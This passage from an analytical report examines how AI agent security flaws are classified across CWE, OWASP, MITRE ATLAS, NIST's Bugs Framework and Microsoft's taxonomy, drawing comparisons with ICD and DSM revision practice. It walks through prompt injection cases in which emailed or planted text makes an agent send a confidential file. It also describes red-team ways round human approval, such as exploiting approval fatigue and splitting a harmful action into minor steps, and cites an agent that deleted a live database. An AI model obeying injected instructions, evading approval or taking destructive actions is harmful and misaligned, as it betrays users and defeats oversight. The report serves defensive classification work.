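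Extension codes can also accommodate new discoveries. The table of code types in *ICD-11 extension codes support detailed clinical abstraction and comprehensive classification* lists the Delta variant under the COVID-19 virus as a more specific infectious agent. WHO could add Delta there without creating another disease.

Combining codes means that coders can sometimes describe the same illness in two ways. ICD-11 has a ready-made code for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes, but a coder may instead combine the codes for unspecified retinopathy and type 2 diabetes. Anyone who counts only the ready-made code will miss that patient. The coding software has rules to catch some of these duplicates. For instance, if a coder combines an unspecified forearm fracture with the shaft of the ulna, the software switches to the ready-made code for that fracture. As of 2022, it had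 no such rule for retinopathy.

It also lacked some useful options. For example, the unspecified code for deafness had no severity setting, so a coder who wanted to record profound deafness had to add one by hand.

Mabon and colleagues expect coders to need time to learn the system, but they give no figures on accuracy or effort compared with ICD-10. Their examples are good evidence that combined codes can hold more detail, but they don't show whether two coders would produce the same cluster from the same patient's notes. Such agreement matters more for CWE, whose users already disagree about single labels.

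### What CWE 5.0 can express

CWE has never been quite a single tree. CWE-1039, for fooled recognition systems, has two parents, and many entries have different parents in different views. But until October 2026 the list could record only that one entry was a child of another, without a field to explain how they differed. According to MITRE's *CWE Version 5.0 and Schema 8.0 Now Available!* (2026), the new data model adds:

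- **Dimensions**, which name the behaviour, resource, technology or property that an entry is about, and can also mark how two related entries differ;
- **Overlaps**, a relationship for the uncommon case in which entries cover some of the same ground;
- **technical-nuance notes**, which explain finer distinctions;
- **custom lifecycle phases**, including a set for AI, which MITRE can attach to ways of introducing, finding or preventing a weakness.

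The ideas behind dimensions are older. In MITRE's *Introduction to Vulnerability Theory*, a program's behaviours act on resources and preserve or change their properties. MITRE's *Schema Documentation* (2026) for the previous data model also defined abstraction levels by the number of dimensions. But readers had to work out which dimensions an entry specified from its name and description.

CIRCL's *CWE-863* shows the new fields in use. For this entry, Incorrect Authorization, MITRE lists the type of behaviour as "Authorization" and its property as "Incorrect". MITRE marks the link to the parent, Improper Authorization, as a difference in property, because the child covers only checks that exist but produce the wrong result. If MITRE fills in these fields consistently, someone could search for every entry about a *missing* safeguard, even though a tree sorted first by type of safeguard scatters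 those entries across its branches.

Overlaps would suit CWE-1039 and CWE-1427, since a CNA can file prompt injection under either and neither is a special case of the other. The AI phases would help too, because MITRE's January 2026 version of CWE-1427 lists inadequate training under "Implementation", the same phase as ordinary coding mistakes. If training had its own phase, a model's developer could find the advice on training separately from the advice for application developers.

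However, MITRE has not yet used these features for prompt injection. Its comparison of CWE 4.20 with 5.0 lists new dimensions for CWE-77 (command injection) and CWE-1426 (unchecked model output), but CWE-1427 (prompt injection) seems to have gained neither dimensions nor an overlap with CWE-1039.

A larger limitation is that dimensions describe an entry in the list, whereas ICD's extension codes describe a particular patient. In November 2026 VulnCheck published three flaws in C-Kermit, a file-transfer program, all under CWE-863. One let an attacker run commands on a server whose owner had disabled them. The other two let a malicious server or sender write to a user's files without the usual confirmation. All three inherit the same dimensions from CWE-863, although only two involve a bypassed confirmation.

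In the CVE records for these flaws, which use format 5.2, the problem-type field holds only the CWE identifier and name. A CNA can write more in the description, but software can't reliably count facts in free text. The format also lets organisations add their own fields, and VulnCheck uses one to name the program that generated the record. A CNA could put a combined code in such a field today, but other organisations' tools would probably ignore it until the CVE Program agreed on a standard form.

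### Flaws as chains

CWE also has two older ways to combine weaknesses. MITRE defines a chain as a set of weaknesses that must be reachable one after another to produce a vulnerability, and a composite as a set that must all be present at once. CWE-690 is a chain with its own entry, in which a program doesn't check whether a function has failed, then tries to use the empty result and typically crashes.

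The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a stricter system. *Bugs Framework (BF)* (Bojanova, 2024) defines a weakness as a cause and an operation that together lead to a consequence, which is an error. The cause is either a bug, meaning a defect in the code or specification, or a fault, such as a wrong size or address. In a vulnerability, each error becomes the fault that causes the next weakness, until a final error allows a security failure.

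Heartbleed, a famous flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, is one of Bojanova's worked examples. The program did not check whether the length stated in a message matched the message's real size (the bug). It then used the false length (the fault) to copy data from memory, read past the end of the message (the final error) and sent secrets to the attacker (the failure). A label for the final error alone would describe reading too much memory but would omit the missing check, which is where the repair belongs.

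Bojanova criticises CWE on similar grounds. Many CVE records leave out part of the chain, and some give the final error as the root cause. CWE's entries have gaps, overlaps and unclear causes, and filling a gap can create a new overlap. Bojanova invented the rival framework and is not a neutral judge of CWE, but these problems are real, and agent flaws show both. The command injection labels in GitHub's advisories often described only the last step after a prompt, and prompt injection now falls under two AI-specific entries.

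It is less clear that the framework would handle agents better. The 2024 publication models input and output checks, memory, and data types in detail. In a presentation, Bojanova (2026) reported that 60 per cent of more than 200,000 labelled CVE records fell under input checks or memory. The framework therefore covers many ordinary bugs, but when an AI office assistant follows a stranger's emailed instructions as if they came from its user, there is no wrong size or memory address to trace. The same email may also fail to mislead the assistant 99 times before it succeeds. Bojanova thinks the framework can describe any security weakness, but someone would first have to define suitable operations for agents.

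### One theft, three encodings

If the CNA for the office assistant may use only one CWE label, the best choice is probably still CWE-356, the entry for missing user interaction, although it doesn't show that an email or even a language model was involved.

A chain can include more of what happened. The steps below borrow Bojanova's cause, operation and consequence, with the closest CWE entry for each.

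| Cause | Operation | Consequence | Closest entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software mixes an outsider's text with the employee's request | The model chooses its next action | A search for the pricing file | CWE-349, mixing untrusted with trusted data |
| The search shows no sign of the outsider's part in it | The file store checks permissions | The assistant receives the file | CWE-441, the confused deputy |
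| The product requires no approval for outgoing files | The assistant sends its reply | The file leaves the company | CWE-356, missing user interaction |

This can be written as CWE-349 → CWE-441 → CWE-356. A defender can see three places to intervene, and could count how often mixed data leads to an unapproved action.

The arrows are slightly misleading, though, because the approval step was missing before the email arrived, so the weaknesses listed before it did not cause it. Under Bojanova's rules, that breaks the chain. NIST's *BF Vulnerability Specification Model* covers cases in which several vulnerabilities must converge before an exploit does harm, and fixing the bug in any one of them is enough to prevent the harm. MITRE's term "composite" also fits well, because the theft needed all three conditions at once.

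A combined code would keep the features separate. Let P1 stand for the provisional code for an agent that acts on text from someone without the necessary authority. In ICD's notation, the theft could be:

`P1 & channel:email & authority:user & persistence:none / CWE-356`

The untrusted text came by email, the assistant used the employee's permissions, and nothing remained in memory for a later session. The slash adds a second core code for the missing check, much as PA60 adds the fall to the code for the broken hip.

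| Encoding | What a defender can count | What it suggests fixing | What it omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label | Products that take an unsafe step without consulting anyone | The missing approval | The email, the model and the permissions used |
| Chain | Each weakness, and the weaknesses that occur with it | Any of the three conditions | The channel, and whether the text was saved |
| Combined code | Cases by channel, authority, missing check or persistence | The missing check, with attention to the channel and permissions involved | The order of events |

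The combined code deals best with the choice between merging and dividing. In Chu's hypothetical refund attack, a customer's PDF plants an instruction that a support agent saves and obeys six weeks later. Its code could be `P1 & channel:file & authority:agent & persistence:saved / CWE-501`, where CWE-501 is the entry for mixing trusted and untrusted data in one structure. Someone measuring how often strangers control agents can count all P1 cases, whether or not the text was saved. A developer designing an agent's memory can select only those with saved text.

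Combined codes would also help a security team choose between defences. Suppose 40 cases have the code P1, of which 15 involved email and 30 had no approval step. An email filter could have helped in at most 15 of those cases, and an approval step in up to 30. With P1 alone, the team would know only that there were 40 cases.

### Agreement, missing facts and awkward totals

Each extra field gives analysts another chance to disagree. In NVD's published comparison, NVD and VulnCheck agreed on 59.5 per cent of single CWE labels. Suppose two analysts agreed that often on the core code and 90 per cent of the time on each of four features. If their disagreements were independent, they would produce the same full code in about 39 per cent of cases.

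That overstates the problem somewhat, because most analyses don't need the full code. A count of attacks by email needs agreement only on the channel. Analysts may also find it easier to agree on how a text arrived than on which mistake was the root cause. Two CNAs that chose CWE-77 and CWE-1427 for the same flaw might well agree that the hostile text came from a folder name. Nobody seems to have tested this on agent flaws, so a trial should measure agreement on each field as well as on the whole code.

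Incomplete records are a more serious obstacle. The table shows an attempt to fill in the four features using the published descriptions of three flaws that CNAs filed under MITRE's CWE-1427.

| Record | Channel | Authority used | Missing check | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strands shell tool, CVE-2026-18733 | A crafted prompt, source not stated | The agent's, on its host computer | Approval existed, but a prompt could turn it off | Not stated |
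| GitLab code review, CVE-2026-15077 | Untrusted content that the AI feature processed | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Salesforce Agentforce Vibes, CVE-2025-64321 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Unclear, though an attacker could change configuration files |

Only three of the twelve cells have a reasonably clear answer. Three records can't represent all CNAs, and the suppliers probably knew more than they published. Even so, new fields would stay mostly empty if CNAs kept writing descriptions like these. A blank would also be ambiguous, since it could mean the agent saved nothing or nobody checked. ICD-11 has a similar problem where coders add a manifestation "if desired". A combined code for agents would need separate values for "none" and "unknown".

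Software can reduce the work but can't supply missing facts. MITRE's *2025 methodology* (2025) reports that the CWE Top 25 team picked out records for possible relabelling and used a language model to suggest labels for them. A similar tool could propose a channel or a missing check from a detailed advisory, but it would have to guess for the Salesforce record, whose description has one sentence about the flaw and one about the affected versions.

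Combined codes also make totals harder to interpret. Five channels, three kinds of authority, four missing checks and two values for persistence would give 120 combinations, several times the number of records that CIRCL lists under CWE-1427. Most combinations would have one case or none, so only counts by one or two features would mean much. Totals can be hard to interpret even with single labels. In MITRE's *2025 key insights* (2025), the count for CWE-269, Improper Privilege Management, nearly triples when its more specific entries are included. Anyone who published a ranking from combined codes would have to state which features they counted and how they treated unknowns.

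CWE would also need something like ICD's rules against duplicates. If MITRE later created a permanent entry for indirect injection, an old record with P1 and an email channel might describe the same thing as a new record with that entry alone. A conversion table could match the two if the old record specified its channel.

Combined coding therefore makes the choice between merging and dividing matter less, but somebody still has to decide which core codes to have and which features to record. One CNA might file the office assistant under P1 and another under CWE-1427. Their totals for each code would differ, but a search for agents manipulated by email would find both records.

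## Should agent failures have a separate catalogue?

Specialists in AI agents could choose their own core codes and features in a list outside CWE. Several organisations already publish catalogues of agent failures, but most of these catalogues classify something other than weaknesses.

### What the existing catalogues classify

OWASP's two lists classify risks. OWASP (2025) released the Top 10 for Agentic Applications on 9 December 2025, with contributions from more than 100 experts, researchers and practitioners. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, name a real case for six of its ten entries, such as EchoLeak for the first entry, Agent Goal Hijack.

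The other list is for applications built on language models, and OWASP (2026) published its latest edition on 3 August. In that list the model is a component of an application, while in the agentic list it is an actor with tools and memory. Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026), a guide from a company that sells AI testing tools, reports that OWASP advises reading both lists because many incidents are on the boundary between them.

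MITRE's ATLAS classifies what attackers do. MITRE (2026) defines the tactic AI Model Access, for instance, by what the adversary is attempting. The security company Zenity helped MITRE add the first 14 techniques and sub-techniques aimed at agents. These appear to have been added in the October 2025 release. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists that release's new techniques, which include Modify AI Agent Configuration and AI Agent Context Poisoning. The latter has separate sub-techniques for an agent's memory and for a single conversation. MITRE also began to grade the evidence for each technique. A technique is "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in an exercise on a realistic system, and "realized" if an attacker has used it in a real incident. CWE has no comparable grade, and one would be useful for weaknesses that researchers have described but nobody has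 found in a product.

Microsoft's taxonomy lists both safety and security failure modes. The company's AI Red Team, which attacks Microsoft's systems to find flaws, published the first version in April 2025. According to Microsoft's *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems Whitepaper*, the team used failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method for identifying how a system could fail and what each failure would cause. The team separated failures unique to agents from older ones that agents make worse. In June 2026, Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* announced a second version with seven more modes.

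Hossain and colleagues use a four-layer taxonomy that sorts attacks by the part of the agent where the attacks arise. They started with 23 candidate categories and reduced them to 13 over three rounds by merging similar attacks.

The table shows where the theft of the pricing file would go in each catalogue, with CWE for comparison.

| Catalogue | What an entry describes | Closest entries for the office assistant |
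|---|---|---|
| OWASP, agentic applications | A risk of using agents | Agent Goal Hijack |
| OWASP, language-model applications | A risk of using a model in an application | Prompt Injection, Sensitive Information Disclosure, Excessive Agency |
| MITRE ATLAS | Something an attacker does | Indirect prompt injection, then AI Agent Tool Invocation |
| Microsoft | A way in which an agent can fail | Cross-domain prompt injection, and perhaps Goal Hijacking |
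| Hossain and colleagues | An attack, by the layer where it arises | Indirect Prompt Injection, in the perception layer |
| CWE | A type of mistake | CWE-356, missing user interaction |

Every catalogue except CWE has an obvious category for the hostile email. The missing approval step is harder to classify. It falls under Excessive Agency in OWASP's language-model list, but that entry also covers tools with unnecessary functions and accounts with unnecessary permissions, which have different fixes.

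Hossain and colleagues chose layers so that the people responsible for each part of an agent could concentrate on the vulnerabilities relevant to it. In this case, the layer would direct them to the wrong part. The attack arises in the perception layer, where the assistant reads the email, but the most practical repair is in the action layer, where the assistant's maker could require approval before the mail tool sends a file.

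ATLAS is more useful to someone watching for attacks than to someone repairing a product. MITRE (2026) mapped attacks on OpenClaw to ATLAS techniques to find the "chokepoint" techniques that attackers rely on. Defenders can monitor for those techniques, but OpenClaw's developers would still have to work out which mistakes let the attacks succeed.

### Why a ranked list can't be a list of root causes

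Until 2026, OWASP ranked its language-model risks entirely by a vote among practitioners. For the new edition it also collected 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The vote counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one-quarter.

Prompt injection came first in OWASP's 2026 list, but on the incident data alone it would have dropped out of the top ten, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an account by a security company. OWASP attributes this to security teams working so hard to prevent prompt injection that fewer clear cases reach the public databases. That is plausible, but some cases may also be hard to identify in the databases, since a command injection label often leaves out the prompt that started the attack. Misinformation, by contrast, ranked near the bottom of the vote and near the top of the incident data, and finished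 seventh.

A ranking is a reasonable way to decide what a security team should worry about, but a developer whose product has a flaw needs a label for it even if the flaw doesn't make the list. MITRE also publishes a ranking, the CWE Top 25, but draws its entries from a much longer list. A weakness that drops out of the Top 25 keeps its number and definition, so CNAs can go on using it.

An OWASP risk that loses its place has no longer list to return to. Insecure Plugin Design had its own entry in 2023. OWASP later divided its concerns between Excessive Agency, for what a tool may do, and Supply Chain, for where the tool came from. The numbers change meaning too:

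| Edition | Meaning of LLM06 |
|---|---|
| 2023 | Sensitive Information Disclosure |
| 2025 | Excessive Agency |
| 2026 | Unbounded Consumption |

Respan advises people to record the edition with each number, which prevents misreadings. This doesn't help much with trends, because anyone comparing several years still has to decide which old entries match which new ones.

OWASP's list has only ten places, which also gives it a strong reason to merge categories. In 2026 it put instructions hidden in images and audio under Prompt Injection, and insecure code written by AI assistants under Improper Output Handling. It reasoned that thin new categories would have fragmented the list for no gain. Merging makes sense for a list people are meant to remember, but it puts more causes under each label. Chu had already found that one OWASP label covered attacks needing different defences.

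The agentic list also mixes different kinds of entries. Agent Goal Hijack is an attack, Cascading Failures is a way damage spreads, and Rogue Agents is a kind of behaviour. Sotiropoulos and colleagues use Replit's deletion of a live database as their example of a rogue agent, and associate the entry with misalignment, concealment and self-directed action. A developer who started from that label would probably examine the model, but Replit's fix was to separate development databases from live ones.

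### How often the catalogues correspond

The choice of catalogue matters because an entry in one doesn't always match a single entry in another, which makes it hard for software to translate between them. The best evidence of this comes from *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026). It collects 487 publicly disclosed cases from 2022 to September 2026, including real incidents, vulnerabilities and research demonstrations, and matches each to the entries on OWASP's agentic list.

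Of the 487 cases, 36 were outside the list's scope, mostly because they involved machines without generative AI. The other 451 received 964 OWASP codes, an average of 2.14 each, and only 101 had exactly one code.

In the office assistant example, the theft would count as Agent Goal Hijack under the registry's rules because an attacker's text redirected the agent. It would also count as Tool Misuse and Exploitation because the agent used a legitimate tool unsafely without exceeding its privileges. A coder could also reasonably label it Identity and Privilege Abuse, since the assistant had inherited the employee's access. None of these labels is wrong, but the totals for each risk would together count the same theft two or three times.

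The average of 2.14 is imprecise. Kumar and colleagues coded 175 cases solely by applying rules to other fields in the record. A second reviewer could see the existing labels while checking them, so nobody measured whether two people would independently choose the same codes. The researchers work for a company that sells agent-security products. Still, independent coders would have to disagree with the registry in a great many cases to bring the average close to one.

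*What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI*, a guide by the software company CyberSaint, notes that prompt injection and excessive agency, two entries in OWASP's language-model list, appear throughout its agentic list. The entries in the two lists therefore can't be matched one to one, even though OWASP publishes both.

Catalogues built for different purposes also have different gaps. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) presents a taxonomy for software that screens one exchange with an agent at a time. The taxonomy covers eight of the ten risks on OWASP's 2025 language-model list but only six of the ten on the agentic list. Its omissions include failures that spread between agents, which can't be seen in a single exchange.

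*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) scored 16 security frameworks against 193 threats to agents. OWASP's agentic work ranked first, with 65.3 per cent coverage, and ATLAS ranked second among those with detailed scores, with 52.8 per cent. But OWASP had direct and specific mitigations for only 14.5 per cent of the threats, and ATLAS for 9.8 per cent. Neither comparison measures one-to-one matches, because a single broad entry can cover dozens of threats.

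Even categories with similar names can have different definitions. The registry's Agent Goal Hijack applies whenever an attacker's content redirects an agent's objective, decisions or actions. Microsoft's Goal Hijacking is narrower. It covers attacks in which the attacker's instructions seem to fit the legitimate task and change the agent's final goal without fully compromising the agent. An email that bluntly ordered the office assistant to send a file would clearly meet the registry's definition, but perhaps not Microsoft's.

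OWASP has tried to make translation easier with an appendix to its 2026 list, which links the ten risks to nine other frameworks, including CWE, ATLAS and OWASP's own agentic list, and specifies the version of each. This will help people find relevant entries, but they will still have to choose a CWE label themselves, because one risk can result from many different mistakes.

### Speed, expertise and accidents

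Probably the most common reason for wanting a separate catalogue is that agents change quickly. Microsoft revised its taxonomy partly because of OpenClaw, which appeared in January 2026. People created more than 2,100 agents with it within 48 hours, and an audit soon afterwards found 512 vulnerabilities. Specialist catalogues can grow fast. ATLAS grew from 66 techniques in October 2025 to 84 a month later, according to *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026).

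CWE is not always slower, though. CWE-1427 took about five months from submission to publication and CWE-1426 even less, whereas Microsoft took 14 months to revise its taxonomy. Describing a new attack is usually quicker than identifying the mistake behind it, and moving the work to another organisation wouldn't change that.

The argument from expertise is better. Microsoft's red team spent a year attacking agents in use and found that getting round human approval worked most consistently. The testers sometimes relied on people growing tired of approving requests, and sometimes split a harmful action into steps that each looked too minor to need review. Microsoft now recommends that the approval prompt summarise the tool calls themselves, because an agent's description of its next action may be misleading.

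A developer who followed CWE-356 and added an approval step could easily miss all this. But Microsoft's findings would be just as useful in the CWE entry, where people who don't know Microsoft's taxonomy would see them. The findings show that MITRE needs help from people who attack agents, but not that it needs a second list.

CWE and CVE do fall short on accidents. Kumar and colleagues' registry has 336 cases in which a generative AI agent acted. Of these, 81 caused real harm, and 34 of the 81 (42 per cent) involved no adversary. These figures don't show how often agents fail in use, because the registry contains only what people chose to disclose. Even so, anyone who studied only attacks would have missed a large share of the known harmful cases.

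This supports keeping a separate registry of incidents. In Kumar and colleagues' registry, linking a record to a CVE identifier is optional.

### What a second list of weaknesses would cost

A separate list of agent weaknesses would duplicate many labels. The flaw in mcp-remote is ordinary command injection, CWE-78. It would also fit OWASP's entries for Unexpected Code Execution and, because the attack came from a malicious tool server, Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities. If the CNA that classified the flaw used only an agent-specific label, a company searching its software for command injection would miss it. If the CNA used both, somebody would have to keep the two labels consistent whenever either list changed.

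Definitions can also drift without close maintenance. Hossain and colleagues describe 13 types of vulnerability, but one of their tables has 15 rows and another has 14. The first table places poisoning of an agent's knowledge base in the interaction layer, and the second places it in the brain layer. An editor could correct these errors quickly, but a shared list needs someone to keep making corrections for years and to explain each change to the people who used the old version.

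The biggest drawback of a separate catalogue is that it would start without CWE's links to CVE records, scanners and the Top 25. Its supporters would also have to persuade CNAs to fill in another field, when CNAs still leave the CWE label off many records. For weaknesses, the gains in speed and expertise don't seem to outweigh these drawbacks.

### The Cloud Security Alliance as a CNA

Specialists could instead assign CVE identifiers to agent flaws while continuing to use CWE. The Cloud Security Alliance, which proposed the six agent-specific entries, suggested a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) covering only agents in its draft note of March 2026. It became a CNA the following month, but with a very different scope.

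The Cloud Security Alliance made the announcement in *CSAI Foundation Announces Key Milestones to Secure the Agentic Control Plane*, a press release about its non-profit foundation for AI security. The Alliance describes its initial scope as "addressing vulnerabilities in our software tools". It could therefore assign identifiers to flaws in its own programs, whether or not they used AI, but not to flaws in OpenClaw or another company's office assistant. The Alliance announced no CVE records along with the authorisation. In its work on agents, it was still organising research with existing CNAs on subjects such as gaps in CVE and NVD and how to coordinate the disclosure of agent flaws.

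The authorisation is therefore not evidence that the CVE Program has accepted the case for an agent-only CNA, or that such a CNA would work. It also gives the Alliance no power over CWE, since a CNA can only choose from existing labels.

An agent-only CNA might still improve the records. Its staff would see many similar cases and could learn to distinguish an approval step that an agent can switch off from one that was never there. It would probably handle fewer commercial products than its name suggests, because the CVE Program gives each CNA the first opportunity to assign identifiers within its own scope, and suppliers such as Microsoft and Amazon already do this for their own agents. Most of its work would presumably come from smaller projects without their own CNA. It would also have to decide whether to accept flaws like the one in mcp-remote, where the software served an agent but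 the flaw could be exploited without manipulating a model.

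## Who should decide on revisions, and on what evidence?

A specialist CNA would still have to choose from the labels that MITRE publishes, so anyone who wants a new label has to persuade MITRE. It isn't clear how much evidence MITRE should require. If it adds a label too early, nobody may be able to apply it consistently, but while it waits, CNAs keep filing cases under labels that don't fit. Revisions to medicine's two best-known lists, the ICD and the DSM, are decided in quite different ways.

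### How WHO revises ICD-11

WHO used to revise the International Classification of Diseases (ICD) about every ten years at an international conference. According to WHO, new diseases appeared while countries were using ICD-9, and there was no way to add them between conferences. Yet ten years was too short for a full revision, because WHO had to consult so many countries that work on the next edition began before anyone had thoroughly evaluated the current one. In 2000, WHO therefore began updating ICD-10 between revisions, and it designed ICD-11 for regular updates.

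Anyone can open an account on WHO's website and propose a new disease, a synonym or a rule for combining codes. Stanfill (2023) told a US advisory committee on health statistics that the site had 20,000 users in 99 countries and that WHO's network had processed 17,300 proposals. Reviewers check whether the science supports a change, whether it makes statistical sense and whether somebody needs it. One committee advises on medicine and another on classification and statistics. Having both makes sense because a medically correct change can still make it impossible to compare this year's figures with last year's.

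Expert review is slow. The medical committee made recommendations on only 56 proposals in 2023, which was twice its previous rate.

WHO also limits how often each kind of change can take effect. The Australian Institute of Health and Welfare (AIHW) explains that minor updates come out every year, new and retired codes every five years, and changes to the coding rules for illness and death every ten. According to *Application Processes for International Classification of Disease (ICD)-11 Update and Revision Proposals*, countries then need time to adopt the changes, two to three years in English-speaking countries and five to six elsewhere, partly because of translation.

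That timetable would be far too slow for agents, whose designs can change several times in five years. But WHO's distinction between changes that affect the statistics and changes that don't would suit CWE well. MITRE could clarify a mapping note in any release, but make changes that relabel many records only on a fixed date.

### The evidence for prolonged grief disorder

The American Psychiatric Association asks for more evidence before it adds a diagnosis to the DSM. The most recent one it added was prolonged grief disorder, intense grief that lasts well beyond what is usual in the person's culture and disrupts their life.

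In 2013, DSM-5 listed a condition similar to prolonged grief disorder, but only as one that needed further study. In 2018, the APA received a proposal to move it into the main text. According to Psychiatric News' *Board Approves New Prolonged Grief Disorder for DSM*, a workshop on the criteria took place in June 2019, the steering committee approved the proposal in January 2020, the public commented that spring, and the APA's board approved it in October, subject to a vote by its assembly. The diagnosis appeared in the revised manual in March 2022, nine years after the provisional listing.

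Kenneth Kendler, the steering committee's vice chair, told the board it should accept the grief diagnosis because the condition met the definition of a mental disorder, there was strong evidence that it was valid, clinicians could apply it reliably, and it would help patients who were not getting suitable care. The Japan Times (2022) reports that, by 2016, trials had shown a therapy designed for intense grief working better than antidepressants and other treatments for depression. The need for a different treatment was therefore part of the case for a separate category, and the need for a different remedy should also be part of the case for a separate CWE entry.

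Researchers also tested the criteria on existing data. Healio's *Prolonged grief disorder scales appear reliable, valid* (2021) describes an analysis of 672 bereaved people from studies at Yale, Oxford and Utrecht. The symptoms were closely related to one another, and the diagnosis was distinct from depression, post-traumatic stress disorder and generalised anxiety. This evidence is useful, but Holly Prigerson, who led the analysis, had also helped to write the criteria. Closely related answers on a questionnaire also don't show that two clinicians would independently give the same patient the same diagnosis.

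The evidence did not settle how long grief must last to count as a disorder. Both main research teams thought they could identify the disorder six months after a death. The APA pressed for a more cautious definition, and its final criteria require 12 months for adults and six for children. The WHO's ICD-11 requires six months for everyone, so an adult whose symptoms have lasted eight months can have the disorder under the WHO's criteria but not the APA's. Both thresholds are defensible, but anyone comparing studies needs to know which one the researchers used.

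### What a new definition does to the numbers

CDC first defined AIDS by the diseases that patients developed. In January 1993 it expanded the definition to include anyone with HIV who had fewer than 200 CD4 cells (a type of immune cell) per microlitre of blood. It also added pulmonary tuberculosis, recurrent pneumonia and invasive cervical cancer to the list of diseases. Campaigners had argued that the old definition missed many women with HIV, who could then have trouble getting disability benefits.

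Health departments reported about 103,500 AIDS cases among adults and adolescents in 1993, more than double the roughly 49,000 reported in 1992. But 54 per cent of the 1993 cases qualified only under the new criteria, and the number that qualified under the old ones fell by about 2 per cent. Someone who saw only the totals would have thought the epidemic had suddenly accelerated.

The expansion was still worthwhile, because it identified people who were seriously ill or soon would be. CDC could limit the confusion because its records showed which criteria each patient met. A CVE record with only a CWE label would not allow the same correction.

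Statisticians have a more general method, which is to classify the same cases under both the old and the new list. When the United States moved from ICD-9 to ICD-10 for deaths in 1999, its National Center for Health Statistics coded about 1.85 million deaths from 1996 under both. For each cause, it then calculated a comparability ratio:

comparability ratio = deaths assigned to the cause under ICD-10 ÷ deaths assigned to it under ICD-9

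The ratio for influenza and pneumonia was 0.698. About 30 per cent fewer deaths count as pneumonia deaths because ICD-10's rules more often attribute a death to an underlying disease that led to the pneumonia.

The ratio can be used to compare years before and after the change. The United States recorded 91,871 deaths from pneumonia and influenza in 1998, under ICD-9, and 63,730 in 1999, under ICD-10. Multiplying the 1998 figure by the ratio, 0.698, gives about 64,100, which is roughly what it would have been under ICD-10. After this adjustment, deaths fell by less than 1 per cent, compared with 31 per cent in the unadjusted counts.

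A category can change even when its ratio is close to 1. If 1,000 deaths move out and another 1,000 move in, the total is unchanged but the category contains different cases, so statisticians also need to know where the cases went.

### When patients and classifiers disagree

Counting cases more accurately can't settle a dispute about what kind of illness someone has. Myalgic encephalomyelitis/chronic fatigue syndrome (ME/CFS), for example, causes severe exhaustion that typically gets worse after exertion. It has no diagnostic test and no established cause.

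ICD-10 places myalgic encephalomyelitis among diseases of the nervous system. Some clinicians would prefer to merge ME/CFS with other conditions that lack a clear physical explanation. In Denmark, Per Fink and colleagues proposed a single diagnosis, bodily distress syndrome, that would cover chronic fatigue syndrome, fibromyalgia and irritable bowel syndrome. Many patients strongly object. They fear that doctors will treat the illness as psychological and recommend exercise that makes it worse, or that insurers will limit their benefits.

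WHO added to the worry by including a mental disorder with almost the same name, bodily distress disorder, in ICD-11. According to *Clinical Descriptions and Diagnostic Guidelines (CDDG) for ICD‐11*, from Dx Revision Watch, a website that follows these revisions on behalf of patients, the diagnosis depends on features such as distress and excessive thoughts and behaviours. It doesn't require symptoms to be medically unexplained, so a doctor who thought a patient with ME/CFS worried too much about the illness might diagnose it.

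In 2017 a WHO official proposed moving ME/CFS to the chapter on symptoms, arguing that there was too little evidence of a neurological cause. Patients' groups opposed the move, and WHO rejected it the following year. According to Dx Revision Watch's *A round up of updates on ICD-11*, WHO also approved notes that exclude myalgic encephalomyelitis and chronic fatigue syndrome from bodily distress disorder. Such notes don't change codes, so WHO could still accept them after it froze the codes in February 2020.

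WHO's decision settled where to count the patients, but it is not evidence that the illness is neurological, and it did not make national versions consistent. Until October 2022, the American version of ICD-10 put chronic fatigue syndrome in the symptoms chapter unless a virus had evidently caused it, while myalgic encephalomyelitis was in the nervous system chapter. The same patient could appear in either chapter, depending on which name the doctor wrote down.

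Model developers, application makers and customers may disagree just as stubbornly about who is responsible when an agent follows a stranger's instructions. MITRE can clarify a boundary between entries without settling that dispute. It could use exclusion notes, as WHO did, but each note should name the entry to use instead. The mapping note on CWE-1427 doesn't do this for indirect prompt injection.

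The comparison is limited because patients can report how a diagnosis affects their lives, and a CWE label doesn't affect anyone's life in that way. People harmed by a manipulated agent may never learn that a CVE record exists, so MITRE is unlikely to hear from them unless it asks.

### How MITRE decides, and who pays

Anyone can make suggestions for CWE, but MITRE makes the decisions. MITRE's *CWE Content Development Repository* asks people who comment on submissions not to carry out their own reviews. Only MITRE's staff may direct changes to a submission or move it to the next phase.

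MITRE's *External Submissions Review Phases* lists 18 phases, but one is rejection, so no submission goes through all of them. If MITRE accepts the initial idea, it asks the submitter for more than ten further kinds of detail, such as consequences and remedies. Its staff then write the entry, give it a number and include it in a release.

MITRE's *Guidelines for Content Submissions* asks for several real vulnerabilities as examples "where known". These are not strictly required, since MITRE published CWE-1434, on model settings, without a clear case among CVE records. The guidelines also warn that a newly discovered weakness may need more research than MITRE can do quickly. They do not ask for evidence that two people would apply an entry the same way, which is the largest difference from the APA's requirements.

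Working groups supply much of the expertise. MITRE credits 26 people with CWE-1461, the new entry on hardware designs that behave differently in simulation. They came from chip companies, universities and government, and included Irena Bojanova, who invented the rival Bugs Framework. The group refined the entry's scope and its relationships to existing entries. CWE also has a board, which a representative of NVIDIA joined in April 2024. MITRE said then that board members advise on coverage and strategy.

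On 3 September 2026 MITRE announced a Cross-Domain Special Interest Group to bring together its earlier efforts on software, hardware, AI and other fields. Core members will meet monthly, and the wider community can attend quarterly workshops. The group's aims include more accurate root cause mapping, so it would be a natural place to discuss agents. It could also bring in people who know the older entries well and might notice that CWE-863 already covers a supposedly new failure of delegation. MITRE had not set meeting dates at the time of the announcement, so it is too early to judge the group's influence.

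The US government pays for CWE through CISA, which MITRE's *A Community-Developed List of Software & Hardware Weakness Types* names as the sponsor. The Homeland Security Systems Engineering and Development Institute, a federally funded centre that MITRE operates, manages CWE.

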